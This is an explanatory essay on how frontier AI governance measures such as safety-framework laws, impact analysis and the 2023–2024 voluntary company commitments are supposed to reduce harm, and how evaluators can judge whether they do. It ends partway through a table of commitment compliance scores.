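# How frontier AI governance measures are meant to reduce harm, and how to tell whether they do

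## What it means to state how a measure reduces harm

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and government programmes that aim to limit harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly all of it dates from 2022 or later. It includes promises that AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024, companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's, statutes in the European Union, California and Illinois, model testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States, and American export controls on AI chips. It is hard to tell whether any of these measures works because the most serious harms they are meant to prevent, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help, have not happened yet.

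*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier" for systems with capabilities at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually set a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which the rule covers a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and some American laws add a revenue test. A frontier safety framework is a document that describes how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. It typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

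These measures can reduce harm only indirectly. A law, for example, leads to fewer deaths only through a series of events, each of which may fail to happen. A causal theory, or theory of change, sets out that series and the assumptions each step needs. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* distinguishes a "logic model", which is the bare sequence of expected results, from a theory of change, which adds the mechanisms, assumptions and risks. Those additions are the harder part, because almost anyone can draw a sequence from a rule to a safer world, and it will look plausible until someone asks what has to be true for each step to lead to the next.

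### Writing the chain down

The general shape comes from older fields of regulation. Governments adopt and enforce a policy to change what firms do, and the change in what firms do is supposed to improve health or the environment, as Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, describe it. Susan Dudley, of George Washington University, draws a similar line from policy design through implementation and behavioural change to pollution levels and then to health. For AI the chain runs:

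measure → regulator's activity → changed behaviour → changed hazard → less harm

"Hazard" here means what a model could do, by itself or when misused, given the safeguards around it. Harm is the injury that results if someone or something triggers the hazard.

Suppose a law requires only that every frontier developer publish a safety framework, which an agency will review. The table below gives the published framework its own line, between the regulator's activity and any change in behaviour, because a company can publish a framework without changing what it does.

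| Link | What has to be true | A sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Law → agency reviews frameworks | The agency has staff who can read a framework critically, and the power to demand a better one | Frameworks arrive and nobody answers them |
| Review → a specific framework | Companies commit to something definite instead of describing current practice in vague terms | No capability thresholds, or thresholds that no test could show a model to have crossed |
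| Framework → changed practice | The people who decide on releases feel bound by the document | No safeguard, test or release date differs from what the company had already planned |
| Changed practice → lower hazard | The tests find dangerous abilities and the safeguards hold against a determined user | Outside testers get round the safeguards in an afternoon |
| Lower hazard → less harm | Would-be attackers cannot simply use another model | Misuse moves to a developer that the law does not reach |

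How many links to divide the chain into is a matter of judgement. Metzenbaum (2015), writing on environmental permits, treats compliance as an intermediate objective on the way to fewer and less severe incidents, and lists others: that firms know of the requirement, understand it and want to meet it. Each of these could be a separate link. Metzenbaum also counts compliance as an end in itself, since a society values lawfulness. That is fair, but someone who values the invented law for this reason is not arguing that it reduces harm, and perfect compliance would satisfy them even if the hazard stayed the same.

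Real AI proposals leave most of their assumptions unstated. Narayanan and colleagues examined five American proposals, including OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk and SB 1047, the California bill that preceded the state's present law, and worked out what would have to be true for each to succeed. Four of the five depend on a government with the talent for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four depend on independent auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems, although earlier research had found that auditors often lack independence and work to poorly scoped standards. All five treat safety frameworks or standards as necessary and disclosure by companies as useful. The proposals agree much less about techniques that would reduce the hazard itself, such as preventing the theft of models, and most of these assumptions appear in only two or three of them. Five proposals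 are a small sample, and the researchers did not test whether any of the assumptions hold. Still, the pattern suggests that drafters agree most about the early steps, such as standards and disclosure, and least about how to make models less dangerous.

One line of criticism holds that a chain is the wrong picture. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulated firms adapt by redesigning products to fall outside a legal category, or by pushing risk onto the businesses that use their models, so that compliance rises while harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz offers no measurements, and a chain can easily include displacement as a failed assumption (the last row of the table). Effects that run backwards are harder to fit in. If crossing a capability threshold brings costly duties, a developer has a reason to set the threshold high, or to test in a way that makes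 the model look weak. The AI policy writer Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, raises the same worry about laws that would take effect only when a model reaches a given test score. A written causal theory should include such feedback loops, because the row of boxes is a starting point and will mislead anyone who takes it for a model of how companies behave.

### Indicators along the chain

Each part of the chain needs its own kind of evidence. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the usual division in a 2012 expert paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The definitions below apply that division to AI.

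An activity indicator tracks what the regulator or the company did under the measure. For the invented law, it might be the number of frameworks published, or the share that the agency reviewed within three months. A behaviour indicator tracks whether the targeted firms acted differently, for example by adding a safeguard they had not planned or holding back a release after a bad test result. An outcome indicator tracks the harm itself, or events close to it.

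Activity is by far the easiest of these to count, but even there the record can be poor. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States. A low figure is informative because a measure that nobody carried out cannot have reduced harm, but a high one is weak evidence that harm fell. Bennear and Coglianese give the standard example from pollution control, where a new enforcement drive may double the number of cases an agency brings without necessarily making the air cleaner.

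Coglianese thinks the best indicators nearly always measure the problem the rule was supposed to solve. Evaluators often can't measure that problem, so they need a proxy. For example, the illness that a toxic chemical causes depends on wind, water, age and many other factors, so Bennear and Coglianese suggest measuring emissions or concentrations instead. A proxy is only as good as its link to the harm. Toxicologists have spent decades studying how emissions lead to illness, but there is no comparable body of work on whether published AI safety frameworks prevent attacks.

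If AI regulators skipped this work, they would not be unusual. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that fewer than half of OECD members include benchmarks and performance indicators when they design rules. The OECD has also found that 21 of its 38 member countries do not assess whether existing regulations achieved their objectives when they review them.

### What would have happened anyway

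Safeguards might improve after the invented law takes effect, but they might also have improved without it. The effect of a measure is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure. Nobody ever observes the counterfactual. Bennear and Coglianese describe an ideal researcher who could travel through time, watching a county under strict regulation and then going back to replay the same years without it.

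Their main example shows how far a plausible story can mislead. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties that failed the sulphur dioxide standard faced stricter rules than counties that met it, and their sulphur dioxide levels then fell faster. But when the economist Michael Greenstone used nearly twenty years of data to compare counties that were alike in income, employment, population and other respects, most of the apparent effect disappeared. The remaining decrease was small, and generally too small to tell from chance.

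Voluntary measures are also hard to evaluate because participants may differ from non-participants before they join. Managers who care about the environment are more likely to join a voluntary programme, and they would probably have run cleaner plants anyway. Comparing members with non-members therefore credits the programme with differences caused by the managers' own convictions. Similarly, if the most cautious AI developers are the first to publish safety frameworks, developers with frameworks will look safer than the rest even if the frameworks change nothing.

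Forecasts of a rule's effect can't replace this kind of work, though they may be less biased than sceptics suppose. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2017) made 34 comparisons of analysts' predictions about environmental rules with the findings of later studies. The analysts slightly overestimated both benefits and costs. They could draw on emissions data and a long record of earlier rules, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate forecasts about AI will be.

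Evaluators distinguish two kinds of causal claim. Attribution assigns a stated amount of the change to the measure, as Greenstone tried to do, and requires a credible estimate of the counterfactual. Contribution means only that the measure was one of several causes. For example, a developer might delay a model after its own tests go badly, at a time when its framework is public, a newspaper is asking questions and two senior researchers have threatened to resign. The law that forced the developer to publish its framework could not have produced the delay alone, but it may have been a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Making causal claims* calls this a contributory cause.

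The evaluation theorist John Mayne turned this idea into a procedure called contribution analysis. TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide for evaluators in higher education, gives four conditions for inferring that a programme contributed to a result. The programme must rest on a reasoned theory of change, its activities must have taken place, evidence must show that the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator must have assessed the other influences. For the delayed model, an evaluator would need to find minutes or messages in which the decision-makers appealed to the published framework, and then ask whether the resignations would have been enough to cause the delay without it. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* advises asking, before any of this, whether the measure is likely to make an important contribution, given its size and the size of the problem. A law that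 imposes a single duty might be too small to contribute much to reducing a worldwide hazard.

Contribution analysis suits cases with few firms and no comparison group, so it often comes up in discussions of AI policy. But it doesn't show how large a measure's effect was, and an evaluator who doesn't examine rival explanations carefully can "find" a contribution almost anywhere.

### Likely steps, unlikely chain

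If each of the five links in the table has an 80% chance of holding, and the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5 = 0.328, or about 33%. The 80% figure is an illustration; nobody has measured it for any AI rule. A rule can therefore be unlikely to work through this route even when every link is likely to hold. For all five to have an 80% chance of holding together, each would need a chance of about 95.6%.

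Independence is a strong assumption. A government that cares enough to staff the agency well will probably also enforce the law, so those links tend to hold or fail together. This raises the joint probability, though never above the probability of the weakest link. A measure may also work by more than one route. For example, publication might help because rival companies copy each other's good ideas, whatever the agency does. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of working, there is a 55% chance that at least one works. The true figure would be lower because the routes would share some links, since both need a framework with something definite in it.

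The multiplication also shows where effort helps most. If four links each have a 90% chance of holding and a fifth has a 30% chance, the whole chain has about a 20% chance. Making one of the strong links certain raises that to about 22%, while doubling the weak link's chance raises it to about 39%. Policymakers often work on the strong links anyway, by hiring more reviewers or specifying a document's format in more detail, because they know how to improve those. The link with the least evidence is the place to look first, though it isn't necessarily false and may lack evidence because nobody has checked it.

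### Counting catastrophes and counting near misses

It is hard to tell whether a measure against catastrophe works by checking whether catastrophes become rarer. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without the measure and 1% a year with it. Halving the risk would be a very good result for any regulation, but it would only raise the chance of five years without a catastrophe from about 90% to about 95%.

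- If the measure has no effect, the probability of five quiet years is 0.98^5, or 90.4%.
- If the measure halves the risk, it is 0.99^5, or 95.1%.

Quiet is what both hypotheses predict. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.05, and this ratio is the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds that the measure works. A person who began at 50% should move to about 51%. Multiplying the odds by ten would take some 227 years without a catastrophe. The opposite result would settle little more: at least one catastrophe within the five years has a probability of 4.9% if the measure works and 9.6% if it does not, so even a disaster would only cut the odds roughly in half. Neither the politician who points to five safe years nor the critic who points to a disaster has shown much about the measure. (Break-even analysis, which asks how much risk a rule would have to remove to be worth its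 cost, gets round part of this problem by not requiring an estimate of the effect.)

Precursor events are a better source of evidence. A precursor event falls short of serious harm but shares causes with it, as a near miss between two aircraft shares causes with a collision. In AI, it might be a safeguard failure during use that staff catch in time. Suppose there are 40 such events a year, but only 20 in the year after a measure takes effect. If events occur independently and the true rate were still 40, a count of 20 or fewer would occur about once in 2,700 years. A count of 20 is about 460 times as likely if the rate has halved as if it is unchanged; for the five quiet years, that ratio was 1.05. Even if the earlier figure of 40 comes from a single year and is itself uncertain, chance alone would produce so large a fall less than once in a hundred tries, so one year of data after the measure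 is enough to detect the change.

That calculation depends on steady reporting. If companies report half as many of their near misses, the count falls from 40 to 20 with no gain in safety, and a new reporting duty can raise the count while safety improves. Events may also cluster, as when one flaw in a widely used model leads to a dozen reports, and then the evidence is weaker than the formula implies. Even a real fall, like the fall in sulphur dioxide in Greenstone's counties, doesn't show that the measure caused it.

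### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Environmental evaluators can often find a comparison group. Bennear and Coglianese imagine a Massachusetts law on pollution from electronics plants. In their example, Connecticut has similar plants but no such law, so a researcher can match plants by size and compare them across the two states. This is harder for frontier AI because only a small number of companies train models at the frontier, and a law usually applies to all of those within its reach from the same day. With so few companies, one company's change of strategy can also hide any effect of the law on the average across companies.

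Developers also sell their models worldwide. A developer generally sells much the same model in Connecticut as in Massachusetts, so a safeguard prompted by one state's law protects residents of the other too. This makes the law's effect harder to measure, because evaluators can no longer use places without the law to see what would have happened without it.

AI changes so quickly that comparing harm before and after a rule, the natural fallback, is unreliable. A model from two years ago differs from today's in what it can do and how people use it, so a change in incidents may reflect the models more than the rule. The rules can also become outdated. Leicht describes how the drafters of the EU's AI Act began with rules for particular uses of AI, added provisions for general-purpose models late in the process, and then saw developers get more out of models by using more computation when the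 model answers instead of when it trains. A threshold based on training operations does not capture that shift. Narayanan and colleagues found that both of the government proposals they examined assumed that training compute stands in for risk. That assumption can therefore be sound when a legislature votes and doubtful by the time the law applies. Evaluators who wait for effects in the outside world may also be too late, since a sudden jump in ability may bring the harm before the trend is visible.

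The regulated companies hold much of the best evidence. Greenstone could use readings from government air monitors, which could be published without any polluter's agreement. The equivalent records for AI are internal test results, logs of failed safeguards and the discussions that precede a release. Outsiders see only what companies publish or are legally required to hand over. The invented law would itself produce material for judging it, because it would force companies to publish their frameworks. But those frameworks would start to appear only once the law was in force, so an evaluator could compare them only with what companies had chosen to release before then.

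## Regulatory impact analysis and rare catastrophes

Regulatory impact analysis is a government's formal study of a rule's purpose, alternatives, costs and benefits, which officials usually carry out before adopting the rule. It is the closest a government comes to writing down a causal theory, because officials can't estimate a rule's benefits without some idea of how the rule produces them. The method was developed for harms that recur often enough to leave data, such as workplace injuries and air pollution, and is much harder to apply to an event that has never happened.

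### From the problem to the monitoring plan

The hypothetical law in the previous section requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks for an agency to review. An analyst assessing it first asks who might be harmed, how much, and why the danger would persist if the government did nothing. Developers might know about a danger but neglect it because others would suffer most of the harm, or they might never have tested for it. Compulsory publication might put pressure on developers who neglect a known danger, but it would not inform those who had never tested for it.

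The next step is to forecast the baseline. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for its officials, defines this as what would happen without new policy, under realistic assumptions about how governments implement existing law. Suppose a law requires eight developers to publish a framework, and six would have done so anyway. The analysis can then credit the law with only two frameworks, and count only the extra work it causes as its cost.

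The analyst then compares the law with other options, such as compulsory testing, liability for damage or a voluntary code. The Commission strongly recommends including options that involve no regulation and wants officials to explain why they dropped any option that had significant support.

Costs are easier to estimate than benefits. For a framework law, they are mostly staff time and legal advice, plus less visible costs such as the value lost when a useful model reaches customers three months late. To estimate the benefits of an ordinary safety rule, an analyst multiplies the yearly number of accidents by the share the rule should prevent and by the value of preventing each one. For an AI catastrophe, the analyst has no count of past accidents, and nobody has measured the share that a published framework prevents.

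The analyst deals with uncertainty by changing the assumptions and checking whether the preferred option changes. The last step is a monitoring plan, which lists the indicators, the people who will collect them and the date of a later evaluation. The European Commission, in its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), wants monitoring to track the problem itself as well as the effects of the rule, so a plan that counted only published frameworks would fall short. It also recommends waiting for at least three years of reasonably full data before evaluating. On that advice, a law that takes effect in January 2027 would not be evaluated before 2030.

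### Where officials have to state the mechanism

The EU calls a causal theory an "intervention logic". In the toolbox, the chain runs from the drivers of a problem to the problem, then to general and specific objectives, and finally to policy options. This explains why an option addresses a cause of the problem. The analysis of impacts covers the remaining steps, from the adopted rule to less harm. For that analysis, the Commission asks officials to list and justify their assumptions and to outline obstacles to compliance. It only recommends that they present the whole logic in one place.

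The Commission requires an impact assessment when an initiative is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects and there is a real choice between options. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body, normally has to approve the draft assessment before the proposal can go forward. But the guidelines are internal instructions that outsiders can't enforce. Officials can also request an exemption because of an emergency, political urgency or the need to protect security-related information. All of these could easily arise for a rule on frontier AI.

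If officials don't set out the intervention logic at the start, someone has to reconstruct it later. European Commission evaluators begin by explaining what the rule was supposed to achieve and how. They use the impact assessment "if available", and otherwise the memorandum and preamble that came with the law. The Commission says that a well-made intervention logic and a good data plan make the later evaluation easier.

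In April 2026 the European Commission promised more impact assessments in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), each narrowed by a "matrix of key impacts" used to select what to study. In the most urgent cases officials may skip the usual assessment and publish a shorter document within three months of adopting the proposal. The shorter document must define the problem, describe the chosen approach and assess the key impacts, including costs and benefits, but it need not compare options or include a monitoring plan. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, objects in *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) that the definition of urgency is broad enough for officials to drop assessments whenever it suits them. The Commission told the group that it would carry out more assessments than before and that the shortcuts would remain exceptional.

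A larger gap comes after the Commission has assessed a proposal, when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can rewrite it. According to the Commission, Parliament has stopped assessing the impact of its amendments and the Council never did so. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, also finds that such assessments are few and that later evaluations fall short in quality. Most of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were added after the Commission had finished its impact assessment.

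American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the original 2003 version with the draft revision that OMB proposed in April 2023 to reflect newer economics. OMB completed the revision that November, but a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records, so the 2003 version applies in 2026.

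That version has perhaps the plainest requirement to explain a mechanism in any of the three systems. An agency must explain how the actions a rule requires lead to the expected benefits, and OMB's example is an explanation of how extra safety equipment would reduce risk. But the circular applies only to federal agencies that write regulations. Congress and state legislatures can pass statutes without any such analysis. California's lawmakers rely on committee analyses instead.

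In Britain, the Green Book covers appraisal, which comes before a decision, and the Magenta Book covers evaluation, which comes after it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials to consider from the outset how they will evaluate a proposal and what resources they will need. Its chapter on a proposal's rationale includes a section on theory of change. The 2026 edition is much shorter than its predecessors and no longer has the word "evaluation" in its subtitle. The government published an updated Magenta Book in May 2026, which the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes as consistent with the Green Book. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* covers theory-based methods, which officials can use to find out whether, how and why a measure caused an effect. Officials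 do this work in more depth for larger proposals, so a small programme may get only a thin account.

| System | Where the mechanism appears | How a measure can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Intervention logic in the impact assessment; evaluators restate it later | Urgency, secrecy, or an amendment by Parliament or the Council |
| United States | The agency explains how required actions produce the benefits | Congress or a state passes a statute instead |
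| United Kingdom | Theory of change in the rationale; evaluators may test it later | Officials judge that a small proposal needs little analysis |

None of these systems covers companies' own safety policies or their promises to governments, even though frontier AI governance has relied heavily on both.

### Break-even analysis

When an agency can't put a value on an important benefit, the 2003 circular tells it to ask how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. This is break-even analysis. For a rule meant to prevent a rare event, the yearly benefit is the cut in the event's annual probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. Setting that benefit equal to the yearly cost gives:

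required cut in annual probability = annual cost / loss per event

The next table shows what a rule that costs $100 million a year would have to achieve to justify its cost. The column on deaths assumes that preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure American agencies use, and that the event causes no other damage.

| Loss per event | Equivalent in deaths | Required cut in annual probability |
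|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | about 77 | 10 percentage points |
| $10 billion | about 770 | 1 percentage point |
| $100 billion | about 7,700 | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | about 77,000 | 0.01 percentage points |

In the formula, doubling the cost has the same effect as halving the loss. In practice, almost all the variation in the required cut comes from the loss, because people disagree about it much more. Two analysts might differ by a factor of three over what a disclosure law costs, but they can easily differ by a factor of a thousand over how bad an AI catastrophe would be, which changes the required cut by the same factor.

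Comparing the break-even reduction in risk with the current risk shows whether a rule could pay for itself. A $100 million rule against a $1 billion event would have to cut the annual risk by ten percentage points to break even, which is impossible if the risk is only 2%. Against a $1 trillion event, the same rule would only have to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one two-hundredth of that 2%.

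An analyst can use break-even analysis to calculate how effective a rule has to be, but still needs a causal theory to estimate how effective it is. Suppose the annual risk of a $1 trillion event is 0.1%, the rule would halve it if every link in its causal chain held, and the chance of all the links holding is 33%, as in the earlier example of five links at 80% each. The expected cut is 0.1% × 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.017 percentage points, and the rule passes the break-even test. If the annual risk is really 0.05%, the expected cut is about 0.008 percentage points and the rule fails.

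If the potential loss is large enough, almost any rule can pass the test on paper. At $13 million a life, the death of everyone alive would be a loss of roughly $100 quadrillion, so a rule costing $100 million a year would break even if it cut the annual probability of that loss by one in a billion. But a rule that raised the probability by slightly more than one in a billion, perhaps by moving a few safety researchers onto paperwork, would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing. Nobody can estimate increases or decreases that small.

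The two versions of Circular A-4 also set different discount rates for future effects. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. A $1 trillion loss thirty years from now is worth about $552 billion today at 2%, but only about $131 billion at 7%. At 7%, a rule therefore has to cut the probability of that loss about four times as much to justify the same cost.

Homeland security is the best-known field for this kind of analysis, because terrorist attacks are also rare and costly. In 2008, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation applied the method to a rule the Department of Homeland Security was considering, which would require stronger identity documents from people entering the United States by land. They used a commercial model of terrorism risk to estimate the expected loss from attacks at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. At that level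 of risk, the rule would have to reduce the expected loss by 7% to 13% to justify its cost. If the true risk was half as large, the rule would have to reduce it by 14% to 26%.

Willis and LaTourrette acknowledged how much their results depended on the risk estimate. In 2010 a National Research Council committee reviewed the department's risk methods and found that, except for those covering natural disasters, none was adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. Critics have also used break-even analysis to challenge the department's spending. John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated in 2011 that full-body scanners at American airports, at $1.2 billion a year, would pay for themselves only if terrorists otherwise attempted more than one airliner bombing from those airports every two years. They assumed that scanners would reduce the risk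 by 5% to 10%, and the threshold would be lower if scanners worked better than that. Their paper still shows that break-even analysis can turn a vague claim about security into a number that people can compare with the record of past attacks.

That comparison is hard to make for frontier AI. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that break-even analysis helps most when officials can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. An airline security analyst can at least count past bombing attempts. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and the plausible benefits of a measure to prevent one range from zero to amounts that would justify almost any expense.

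### How well the forecasts have held up

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, is the best-known check on forecasts of what rules will cost. It compares forecasts with later studies of actual costs for 28 rules, mostly from the American agencies for the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was more than 25% above the later figure for 14 rules and more than 25% below it for three.

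The two main agencies often accurately estimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. When they were wrong, their estimates were too high about as often as too low. Total costs were lower than forecast mainly because the rules did less than the agencies expected. Fewer firms complied, or there was less pollution to remove than the baseline assumed. A rule that costs less for this reason probably also delivers less, so the agencies may have overestimated the benefits too. Rules based on economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. Their unit costs were consistently lower than forecast, partly because firms found cheaper technology that nobody had predicted.

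In a later paper (2006), Harrington examined costs and benefits together for 61 rules. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was accurate for 16 rules, too high for 24 and too low for 21. Agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs, so the errors partly cancelled out in the ratio. Morgenstern's later comparisons gave similar results.

These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary regulation. The rules that were chosen for later study may not be typical, but the results don't support the view that officials routinely invent benefits to get their rules through. The largest errors, however, came from misjudging the baseline and how many firms would comply, and analysts of frontier AI have little experience with either. None of the studies could test a forecast about a catastrophe that did not occur, because there was nothing to measure. Errors in costs and benefits may partly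 cancel for an air-quality rule, but they need not for a law whose cost is known within a factor of three and whose benefit might be zero.

### Whether evidence has to come first

Most impact analyses assume that the harm is real, but people dispute whether the worst AI risks are. During California's 2024 debate over SB 1047, many opponents of the bill called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, conceded at the time that nobody had yet seen a model help an amateur build a biological weapon. It added that with luck nobody ever would, because only such a disaster would settle the dispute.

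The best case for holding back starts with the unreliability of the risk estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for human extinction through AI. The estimates are therefore personal judgements expressed as percentages. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

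Costly rules can also cause harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual concerns: rules can protect established firms, lock early assumptions into law, and push companies to move elsewhere or evade the rules in the ways Paz describes. If the danger turns out to be small, the public will have suffered these harms for nothing.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof biases regulation towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They add that AI companies control much of the information that would reveal other harms. They compare the present debate with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They conclude that the first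 aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and set out 15 goals for doing so.

The history of smoking is weaker support for acting without proof than it seems. By the mid-1960s the evidence against smoking was already strong, and the tobacco companies were denying it. This shows that an industry can misuse a demand for proof, but not that governments should act without it. The argument about who controls the information is stronger. If a few companies hold the best evidence about dangerous capabilities, the public can infer little about the danger from a lack of public evidence, and waiting won't change that.

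*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, *Science*, 2025) gives evidence a more central place, arguing that policy should both follow scientific evidence and help generate it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want much of this too, so the two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest.

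Rules that produce evidence can be worthwhile even for someone who rejects stricter ones. Suppose a strict rule would cost $2 billion a year. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and if it is, the rule would prevent an average of $6 billion of harm a year. The rule's expected benefit is therefore $1.2 billion a year, which is less than its cost. Now suppose that a testing and disclosure law would show for certain whether the danger is real, and the government would adopt the strict rule only if it was. The strict rule would then have a 20% chance of producing a net gain of $4 billion a year, for an expected gain of $800 million. If the disclosure law cost $100 million a year, its expected net benefit would be $700 million a year.

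All these figures are invented, and the least realistic assumption is that the disclosure law is certain to reveal a real danger. If it does so only half the time, its expected gain falls to $400 million, and if it does so less than one time in eight, it isn't worth its cost. The government must also act in time on what it learns. A sceptic can fairly say that disclosure laws are easy to defend as cheap sources of information, and that few people check afterwards whether anyone learned anything from them.

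The harder objection to waiting for evidence is timing. The Transformer article suggested that legislation might take another 24 months after a danger became visible, which is a long time in AI. It favoured if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Bommasani and several of the same co-authors had suggested a similar "blueprint" in 2024 that would match possible future findings to policy responses. Under such a scheme, a company has to make a plan and test its models regularly, but the restrictions apply only once the evidence exists. This answers much of the case for restraint, since nobody pays for strict safeguards against a danger that never appears.

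It also makes the safeguards depend on the tests, since a test that misses a dangerous ability leaves them switched off. The Transformer article acknowledged that the field needed to get much better at designing such tests. People who expect the tests to give clear warning have good reason to wait until a threshold is reached before accepting costly rules, but those who expect the warning to come late, or to stay inside a company, have reason to want some safeguards earlier and to accept that some of the money may be wasted.

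## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

Impact-analysis rules don't cover companies' promises, so no official had to write down how the first major AI commitments would reduce harm. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments sponsored. The two sets can be treated as one case because nine companies made both and the Seoul text repeats most of the White House list as current best practice.

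The usual theory is that a company which promises something in public will lose the trust of customers, staff or officials if it breaks its word:

public promise → cost of breaking it → better practice → lower hazard → less harm

There is also a second route, in which legislators turn a promise that has proved workable into law.

### What the companies promised and what others said it would do

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having testers attack them to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model. In addition, they promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, issue public reports, research social risks, and use AI for problems such as cancer.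 Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The text includes no deadlines, monitoring or penalties, and Fortune (2023) noted that it did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

The Seoul promises are narrower and more exact. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is effectively an if-then commitment. But companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and may withhold commercially sensitive details.

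Neither text mentions a consequence for breaking a promise. The sponsors spoke of accountability without explaining where it would come from. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said the Seoul commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability" and, as Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* reported, set a precedent for global standards. The groups that grade the companies have described the reputational mechanism more clearly. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, says its grades are meant to create "reputational pressure". The White House text included the second route from the start. It calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

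### Scoring the White House signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether each of the sixteen signatories had kept its commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

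The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The agreement was much better than chance, but the scoring still involved a lot of judgement, partly because phrases such as "protecting children" have no definite test.

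The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. No other company scored above 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
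|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

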